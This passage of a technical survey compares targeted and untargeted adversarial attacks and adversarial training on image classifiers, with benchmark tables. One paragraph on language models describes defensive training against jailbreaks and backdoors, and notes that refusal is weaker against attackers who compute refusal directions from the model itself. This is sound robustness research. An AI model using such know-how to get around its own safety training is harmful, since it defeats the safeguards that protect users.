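2. PGD then raises the difference $z_t - z_y$ between the two logits.
3. If the classifier makes any error along the way, even one other than $t$, the image counts as broken.
4. Otherwise the tester moves on to the next wrong class. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

The goal is therefore still untargeted, and the targets only direct the search.

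Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a one-dimensional example, to which the version below adds numbers. Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and A is the true class. The logit of B minus that of A is δ − 1.5, and the logit of C minus that of A is −2δ − 1.5. B's logit never exceeds A's, but C's does when δ is below −0.75. An untargeted attack on the margin increases the logit difference for whichever wrong class has the higher logit at the current δ. If δ starts positive, that class is B, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and stays there. Half of all random starts therefore fail, and two starts find the error only 75% of the time, whereas one run aimed at B and one aimed at C always find it.

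They repeated this with a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two random starts, the untargeted attack succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs where an error existed, and on 92.4% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. MultiTargeted never fails in this setting. They prove that it finds the best perturbation whenever the logits are linear across the whole budget, because a linear difference between two logits has no local maxima below the global one. The margin can have such maxima because it is the maximum of several of these differences.

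Real networks are not linear, although adversarially trained ones are often nearly linear around ordinary images. The table gives robust accuracy when each attack was allowed the same number of gradient computations per image, 1.8 million on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |
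| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted removed about half a percentage point more accuracy on CIFAR-10 and slightly less on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear, so using many starting points matters more there than the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, extra starts hardly helped the untargeted attack, and MultiTargeted with one start per class did better than untargeted PGD with hundreds of starts.

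The choice of attack can also change which network looks more robust. Under untargeted PGD, an ImageNet network with extra denoising layers seemed more robust than the same design without them, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined targeting with a loss that a network can't distort by making its logits very large or very small. They call it the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). If $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ are the logits sorted from highest to lowest, the untargeted and targeted versions are

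$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}, \qquad \text{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}.$$

The attack raises this value. The targeted loss becomes positive once the target's logit exceeds that of the true class.

Suppose four classes have logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first class is the true one and the third is the target. The targeted loss is (1 − 5)/(5 − 0.5), or about −0.89. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −400/450, which is the same value, and adding 10 to every logit doesn't change it either. However, multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the cross-entropy of the true class from 0.15 to practically zero and makes the plain margin 100 times larger.

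The targeted version averages the third- and fourth-largest logits in its denominator because, with the untargeted denominator, an attack aimed at the third-ranked class would have a loss of exactly −1 as long as the ranking stayed the same, and so no gradient to follow. The targeted loss therefore needs at least four classes.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made this loss part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that works without tuning:

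- APGD with the cross-entropy, untargeted. APGD is a form of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image and uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

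An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the robust accuracy of six of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 for the CIFAR networks and 4/255 for the ImageNet network.

| Network | No attack | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
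| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 44.5% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 84.4% | 50.1% | 50.3% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang | 91.5% | 56.6% | 48.4% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues | 59.2% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 28.5% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

The targeted DLR attack lowered these networks' accuracy by 0.5 to 38.5 points more than the untargeted cross-entropy attack did. Comparing the columns also helps separate the two faults of untargeted attacks. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and changing the loss alone lowered accuracy by another 35 points. On Ding and colleagues' network, one of the two that Schwinn and colleagues found overconfident, changing the loss made no difference, but adding targets lowered accuracy by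 another 8.5 points.

Croce and Hein tested both versions of DLR on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Adding targets lowered the measured accuracy by a median of 2.75 points and by at most 12.5. This comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, which got nine runs per image while the untargeted one got five. Gowal and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with equal computation for both versions, and found a smaller gain. On MNIST, adding targets usually made the DLR attack slightly weaker, and Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on every network where their results differed.

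Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had published for 48 of 49 networks, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. The accuracy it measured was never more than 12 points above the lowest of the four, while the cross-entropy attack's was up to 89 points above.

### The cost with 1,000 classes

Targeting every wrong class becomes expensive as the number of classes grows. With 100 steps per target, the number of gradient computations per image is as follows:

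| Classes | Targets | All wrong classes | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 | 900 |

AutoAttack keeps its compute constant by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On ImageNet this leaves out 990 classes, and an attack on any of them might have succeeded. The risk of missing a successful attack is probably small, since high-scoring classes are usually the nearest. On three ImageNet networks, Gowal and colleagues found more errors by targeting just the top two classes than by running untargeted PGD with the same compute.

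Targeting reduces the computation FAB needs because the targeted version compares only two classes at a time. The untargeted version needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which is too slow and takes too much memory with 1,000 classes.

AutoAttack also takes much less computation than the most exhaustive searches. Its gradient attacks take 1,900 steps per image in total, and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 queries, compared with MultiTargeted's 180,000 gradient computations. The two attacks still reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to nearly the same level, 53.08% for AutoAttack and 53.07% for MultiTargeted.

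### When targeted tests make a defence look too good

A targeted test can also overestimate robustness if it tries only one target per image. If an attacker could push an image into only two of the nine wrong classes, a randomly chosen target would be one of those two 22% of the time.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, because untargeted ones often just make the classifier confuse similar breeds of dog. Their defence adds a penalty to the training loss when an image and its adversarial version produce different logits. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under the strongest of several attacks aimed at random or least-likely classes, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. Each attack ran for at most ten steps.

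In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a targeted PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.6% and made it predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original test's main fault was therefore its short search, and the choice of targeted attacks made little difference with this many steps.

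The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues reported results for an Inception v3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network that Kannan's group had released. Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues' comparison table also gives 1.5% as the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method, but Kannan and colleagues' paper reports that figure for an older method by Kurakin's group.

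Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, did compare attacks on a single network. They used another of the released models, which classifies the smaller images of Tiny ImageNet, and gave every attack random targets:

| Targeted PGD attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| 10 steps, one start | 31.8% |
| 400 larger steps, one start | 10.0% |
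| 400 larger steps, 100 starts | 3.6% |

Untargeted attacks can fail in the same way. Logit squeezing, a related defence that penalises large logits, seemed to give 70.6% robust accuracy on MNIST against a standard untargeted PGD attack. Mosbach and colleagues reduced this to 5.0% by using larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts. They found that these defences make the loss surface bumpy, so most searches get stuck before they find an input that the classifier gets wrong.

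Adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training may still improve robustness a little. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 37.0%.

### Choosing a target with few queries

Running nine attacks per image isn't always possible. An attacker who sees only a model's output probabilities, and can send it a limited number of images, has to use each query well. *Opportunistic Target Selection*, from May 2026, proposes starting with an untargeted attack and soon committing to one class:

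1. For a few iterations, the attacker lowers the true class's probability.
2. They then pick the wrong class that currently has the highest probability.
3. From then on, they raise that class's probability until the model makes any error or the iterations run out.

Switching at any point between iteration 5 and iteration 500 does not significantly change the results. The table gives success rates on 100 ImageNet images for a standard ResNet-50, with a budget of 8/255 and up to 10,000 iterations. SimBA changes the image in one fixed direction at a time. Square Attack normally uses the margin as its loss, but here it used cross-entropy.

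| Attack | Untargeted | Early commitment | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 14% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 53% |

The choice of target class matters, since committing to a random one was much worse than having no target. The highest-scoring wrong class on the clean image was almost as good a target as the highest-scoring wrong class after a few iterations, which supports the way AutoAttack chooses its nine target classes.

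Early commitment gave no benefit when Square Attack used its usual margin loss, which already tracks the leading wrong class at every step. With up to 15,000 iterations, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with or without early commitment. Early commitment also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks, although that test covered only 50 images. On most of those images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never succeeded. Targeted attacks therefore measure the robustness of such networks better when they try several classes than when they commit early to one.

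### What today's benchmarks run

AutoAttack is still the usual test. Scionis and colleagues call it the de facto standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four component attacks that AutoAttack had in 2020: untargeted APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with DLR, targeted FAB and Square Attack. Standard practice combines targeted and untargeted attacks and counts any misclassification as a success.

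Some researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, a difference as large as MultiTargeted's gain over untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10.

Developers can, deliberately or not, build defences that resist only the attacks in a fixed set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, to *RobustBench*. Its leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

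The choice of attack has affected the ranking on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255. The top network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% by both measures. The runner-up, which adds a component called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and would rank first by that measure. Its accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack that replaces the gradient of the added component with an approximation.

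Scionis and colleagues object to testing at a single budget because a failed attack can be mistaken for robustness. They recommend measuring how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

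## Does adversarial training work better with targeted or untargeted examples?

Training on untargeted examples usually gives a more robust network, although few experiments have compared the two kinds directly. In testing, attacks that target several classes in turn find errors that untargeted attacks miss. But a tester can run nine attacks on each image, whereas training normally makes one new example per image at each step, and an example that targets a random class is often weak.

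### Where the target class enters

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Bigr]$$

$J$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training data. In practice, developers alternate between the two halves of the formula:

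1. They take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. They hold the weights fixed and attack the current network, which gives an altered version of each image.
3. They compute the loss of the altered images under the correct labels and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. They discard the altered images, because the network has changed, and continue with the next batch.

Targeting a class $t$ changes only step 2, where the attack lowers $J(x+\delta, t)$ instead of raising $J(x+\delta, y)$. If the attack pushes a photograph of a dog towards "airplane", the network still trains on it with the label "dog".

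Engstrom and colleagues point out that adversarial logit pairing, which used targeted examples in training, departs from the formula because its inner search does not maximise the loss that training is meant to lower. A perfect untargeted search finds the perturbation within the budget that has the highest loss on the true class, so a targeted search can at best match it.

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is the correct one. An untargeted attack might change the logits to 2, 3 and 0, while an attack targeting the third class might reach only 2, 0.8 and 1.6 before it hits the perturbation limit. The loss on the true class is 1.35 for the untargeted example and 0.68 for the targeted one, which the network still classifies correctly. In training, the gradient that raises the true logit is about two thirds as large for the targeted example (0.49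 compared with 0.74).

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) offers some theory on why adversarial training works. It analyzes a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial data with two kinds of features. Robust features are strong but appear in few patches of an image, like a cat's ears, and non-robust features are weak but appear in many. The paper proves that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, which a small perturbation can replace with those of another class. Adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones. The attack in the proof takes one step that lowers the true class's score, so the result covers untargeted examples and doesn't show how using targeted ones would change it.

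### The first comparison on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet in 2016 and tried several ways of making the examples. They trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 of them with adversarial versions and leaving the other 16 clean. Their loss for a batch of $m$ images with $k$ adversarial ones was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{clean}} J(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} J(x_i', y_i)\Bigr).$$

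With λ = 0.3, the adversarial half of the batch carried about 23% of the weight. A network trained at one fixed perturbation budget ε became robust only to that budget, so each image got a new ε between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. These values came from the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, which gave about 70% of the images a budget below 8.

All the examples came from a single gradient step. The table gives accuracy after 90,000 training steps, with FGSM as the test attack.

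| Examples in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| One step to a random target | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| One step to the least-likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Random noise of the same size | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

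Random and least-likely targets worked equally well. The differences of up to 0.3 points are within the sampling error for 50,000 test images. Noise didn't help, so the direction of the perturbation matters. FGSM with the true label has much higher figures against the attack, but those figures are an artefact, so Kurakin and colleagues recommended the two targeted methods.

### Label leaking

In a longer run of 150,000 steps, the FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. An attack that works can't make a classifier more accurate. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the perturbation was revealing the true label, and called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

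A linear classifier with two classes shows how this can happen. If the classes have weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the FGSM perturbation is

$$-\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_1 - w_2) \ \text{ for images of class 1}, \qquad +\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_1 - w_2) \ \text{ for images of class 2}.$$

Every image in a class gets the same pattern, and the two classes have opposite patterns. A network with some spare capacity could ignore the photograph and classify the image by its pattern. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, but training can make it more uniform within each class because this lowers the training loss.

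A random target breaks the connection between the pattern and the true class, because the pattern then depends on an almost unrelated class. The least-likely class comes from the network's own output, so choosing it doesn't require the label either. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested on one-step least-likely examples scored, as expected, higher on clean images (77.3%) than on adversarial ones (73.4% at ε = 8). The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied and harder to predict.

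No one had noticed the effect in earlier work on small images. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network and found that it also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000.

Avoiding the true label doesn't always prevent leaking. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) saw leaking without it in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step least-likely examples, and it scored 92.6% on clean images and 97.9% on FGSM images. With only ten classes, the least-likely class probably reveals a good deal about the true one. If "truck" is the least likely class for most frogs, for instance, a pattern that points towards "truck" suggests that the image is a frog.

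### Why one step was not enough

The targeted networks had a more serious problem. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step least-likely examples kept 73.9% accuracy against the same one-step attack at ε = 16. They then attacked a network trained in the same way with the iterative versions:

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, least-likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
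| Iterative, least-likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, untargeted | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified only 1.5% of iterative least-likely examples correctly, barely more than a network with no adversarial training. On the untargeted version, it did slightly worse than the network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues also put iterative examples into the training batches, but this took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy and did not make the network more robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

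On MNIST, Na and colleagues got much better results with the same one-step least-likely training. At a budget of 0.3, their 20-layer network kept 89.0% accuracy against iterative least-likely attacks but only 60.2% against iterative untargeted ones, so robustness to far-away targets didn't carry over fully to the nearest errors. Adding a penalty for differences between the network's internal features for a clean image and its adversarial version raised the two figures to about 97% and 89%.

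### How untargeted PGD became standard

Mądry and colleagues got iterative training to work in 2017. For CIFAR-10, they started each search at a random point within a budget of 8, took seven untargeted steps of size 2, and trained only on the resulting images. Kannan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over earlier iterative training to the random start, which makes the attack stronger. The data also differed, so the random start may not fully explain the improvement.

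This method became the standard because it follows the min-max formula directly, using PGD to approximate the inner maximum, and because networks trained with it kept most of their accuracy under longer attacks. In Wang and Zhang's reproduction, the network scored 51.2% against seven steps, 47.6% against 20 and 47.2% against 100. Their network trained on one-step FGSM without a random start scored 99.1% against one step but 0% against seven.

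The strength of the training attack matters less than this history suggests. Wang and Zhang also trained a network against an attack with only two steps of size 8, and it scored 46.2% against the 100-step attack, one point below the network trained with seven steps. Most of the robustness seems to come from the random start and the second step.

### Random targets on ImageNet

Some groups kept using targets on ImageNet to avoid trivial errors between similar classes. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) followed the usual protocol of the time and drew a random target for each image in training and testing. Their training attack took 30 steps of size 1 with a budget of 16, starting from a random point in 80% of the batches and from the clean image in the rest. They used no clean images in the weight updates. Because each update required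 30 attack steps, training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

The ResNet-152 kept 52.5% accuracy against a 10-step attack and 39.2% against a 2,000-step attack. Adding four blocks that smooth out noise in the network's internal features raised these figures to 55.7% and 42.6%. The attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so it had clearly converged. An entry based on the method also won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks, where an image counted as correct only if the network withstood all 48.

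But every white-box test used random targets, and with 1,000 classes, a random target is almost never the easiest one. Wang and Zhang reported results under both kinds of attack for the ResNet-152 without the extra blocks and for their own ResNet-152. They trained theirs with two-step attacks on the most confusing class (the wrong class with the highest probability) and also slightly altered the training labels. All the figures are for a budget of 16.

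| Network | Steps | Random targets | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 10 | 52.5% | 17.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | 100 | 41.7% | 7.3% |
| Wang and Zhang | 10 | 46.5% | 19.8% |
| Wang and Zhang | 100 | 26.6% | 7.4% |

Xie and colleagues' network withstood 100-step attacks with random targets on 41.7% of images, but untargeted ones on only 7.3%. It did 15 points better than Wang and Zhang's network against random targets and no better against untargeted attacks, which suggests that training on random targets partly taught it to resist that kind of attack in particular. Wang and Zhang offer the same explanation, but they add that Xie and colleagues used more than ten times as much computation, so the choice of targets may not account for the whole difference.

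These networks still had some robustness to smaller perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) tested several ImageNet networks, including the denoising one, with untargeted attacks. At a budget of 16/255, all of them scored below 8%, a weakness that random-target tests had hidden. At 4/255, adversarial training reached 39.7%, and the paper's own method, a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each training image, reached 47%.

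### Direct comparisons of target choice

Very few experiments change only the target during training and then test with strong untargeted attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used one-step attacks for both training and testing in their comparison. Wang and Zhang's one-step experiment on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, is more informative because they also tested with a seven-step attack. Both test attacks in the table are untargeted and start from the clean image.

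| Examples in training | Random start in training | Clean | One-step test | Seven-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (FGSM) | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Least-likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Untargeted (FGSM) | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least-likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

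Without a random start, only targeting the most confusing class avoided a total collapse. With a random start, targeting that class worked about as well as the untargeted attack, even when tested against a 20-step attack (43.4% and 42.9%). This makes sense, since the untargeted gradient already puts most of its upward push on the most probable wrong class. Targeting the least-likely class was about 12 points worse. Wang and Zhang suspect that its examples are too weak to teach the network much. On the network they trained with FGSM and a random start, a one-step least-likely attack left 75.5% accuracy, while the other two attacks left about 55%.

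The best evidence for multi-step training is in an appendix to *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023). Levi and Kontorovich propose a method that gives each class's adversarial images their own label. A CIFAR-10 network, for example, learns "dog" and "adversarial dog" as separate classes, but either prediction counts as "dog" when the network is used. They train it on random targets, and in the appendix they test whether random targets also help standard adversarial training and TRADES. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

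| Training method | Untargeted | Random target | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.52% | 45.94% | Not tested |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 52.32% | Not tested |
| Split classes | 44.13% | 40.08% | 34.42% |

Untargeted examples gave the highest robust accuracy with all three methods, and targeting the least-likely class gave the lowest where Levi and Kontorovich tested it. Switching to targeted examples lowered robust accuracy by 5.6 points for standard training but by less than one point for TRADES. They don't explain the difference. Clean accuracy rose in every case, by almost 3 points for standard training and about 1 point for TRADES. With split classes, it rose from 92.18% with untargeted examples to 95.01% with random targets and 95.67% with least-likely targets.

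One would expect the same result from training with a smaller perturbation budget. A perturbation towards a distant class often fails to reach it, so the network trains on easier images, loses less clean accuracy and gains less robustness. If this explanation is right, random targets have no special benefit, and a developer could probably get a similar trade-off by lowering ε, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

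The one decent argument for targeted examples is variety. Untargeted attacks mostly end in a few similar classes, so the network may train on a narrow set of errors. Levi and Kontorovich chose random targets partly for variety, because their method requires the network to learn what adversarial images of a class look like in general. But in their results, the added variety didn't make up for the weaker attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) proposes instead to reweight the pairs of classes that the network confuses most. An untried compromise would be to choose targets at random from the two or three nearest wrong classes.

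### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remains attractive because it needs a fraction of the computation of multi-step training, and most work on it now uses untargeted FGSM with a random start. It can still fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been gaining robustness for several passes through the data suddenly becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack it trains on but loses all resistance to stronger attacks.

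In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in the 13th pass of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its most robust | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 17.85% | 12.63% |
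| At the end of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| At the end, with an extra loss term | 73.34% | 44.15% | 33.99% | 21.00% | 14.76% |

Someone who looked only at the clean and FGSM columns would think the network had improved greatly.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker hides in the training data so that the network gives a particular answer whenever the pattern appears. In the collapse, the FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern for each class without any attacker, and the network learns to recognize these patterns through a partly separate pathway. This closely resembles label leaking, which was reported ten years earlier.

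The last row of the table is the best evidence that the pattern shared by the perturbations causes the collapse. The researchers added a loss term that rewards perturbations for differing from the running average for their class, and this prevented the collapse. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also helped, but only for a while. The researchers also propose penalizing weights that are far from their layer's average.

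Choosing the target well doesn't seem to be enough to prevent label leaking. Wang and Zhang targeted the most confusing class, which worked with one step at a budget of 8, but at 16 the leaking was severe and they had to use two steps.

### Which examples to attack, and how much they should count

Recent work mostly assumes untargeted attacks and focuses on which images to attack. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only a quarter of each batch and leave the rest clean. They choose images at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin between the true class and its nearest rival, so images near a class boundary are chosen most often. On CIFAR-10, they test with a 40-step PGD attack that has a budget of 8/255.

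| Images attacked in training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Choosing by margin beat attacking everything by 2.2 points, but I would not rely much on that difference, for reasons visible in the table.

A network without adversarial training normally scores close to zero against PGD, so a score of 11.55% suggests that the attack was weak. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, the opposite of what would be expected. Training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although the paper describes this as nearly a twofold reduction.

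Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, study the images a network gets wrong most often during training and argue that attacks make them disproportionately harder. In a simple two-class model, the training signal from an image at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary is roughly $1 - \sigma(d)$, where σ is the logistic function. An attack that moves the image one unit towards the boundary raises the signal from 0.38 to 0.62 if $d$ = 0.5, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 if $d$ = 4.

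Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this. Late in training, after the learning rate drops, the network starts to classify the 10,000 hardest training images correctly under attack, just as its robust accuracy on test images begins to fall. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network is memorising these images, and find that leaving them out improves robustness. Since it is difficult to know how many to leave out, they keep them all and soften the labels instead, giving the correct class less probability for harder images.

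This finding is compatible with that of Ye and colleagues, even though they concentrate on difficult images. Their selection rule uses the size of the margin but ignores its sign, so it favours borderline images and passes over those that the network gets badly wrong.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* weights each adversarial example according to its loss. Zhang and colleagues take gradient steps with added random noise to sample small perturbations with a high loss, rather than searching for the single worst one. Each sample $x'$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-cJ(x',y)}$, where $c$ is a positive constant, so examples with a higher loss count less. With $c$ = 1 and losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 59%, 36% and 5%.

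That is almost the reverse of the min-max formula. The goal also differs, since Zhang and colleagues want to raise the share of randomly drawn perturbations that the network withstands, and they report consistent gains on that measure. A network could do well on it and still be fooled by a few perturbations within the budget. The sampling method they build on covered only targeted attacks, and they developed an untargeted version for training.

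### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench's top network scores 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, almost 30 points more than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores under AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues write that recent research has concentrated on using more training data, which helps adversarial training more than ordinary training. The choice of target has played little part in published explanations of this improvement.

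### Targets in language models

For language models, a target can be the more natural choice, because developers often know exactly which behaviour they want to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) introduced targeted latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. The attack searches for a small change to the activations that makes a specific bad behaviour more likely, such as complying with a harmful request, and the model is then trained to refuse despite the change. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated Llama 2 7B's refusal in fewer directions of the activation space. The model withstood attacks that used refusal directions from other models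 better than before, but it was more vulnerable when the attacker computed the direction from the model itself.

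## Can confidence reveal an attack, and does training make it more reliable?

The simplest way to let a classifier refuse to answer is to reject every input for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, such as 90%. This stops attackers who quit as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. It does little against attackers who continue until the confidence is high, unless training has limited how confident the classifier becomes in wrong classes.

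### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

An attack that minimizes the change to the input ends just past the boundary between two classes, where the top two logits are almost equal. Neither class can then have a probability much above 50%, so a 90% confidence threshold rejects the example. But when only one other class has a significant probability, a logit margin of just 2.2 gives 90% confidence, and an attacker can require that margin by setting κ.

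In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) tested the rule against such attackers. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. For each image, they ran PGD towards each of the nine wrong classes, with 10 random starts and 100 steps, and kept the wrong answer with the highest confidence. The adversarially trained network came from Mądry and colleagues, who trained it with a budget of about 0.03.

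| Training | Budget | Threshold | Images fooled, no rejection | Images fooled, with rejection | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.90 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
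| Adversarial | 0.03 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

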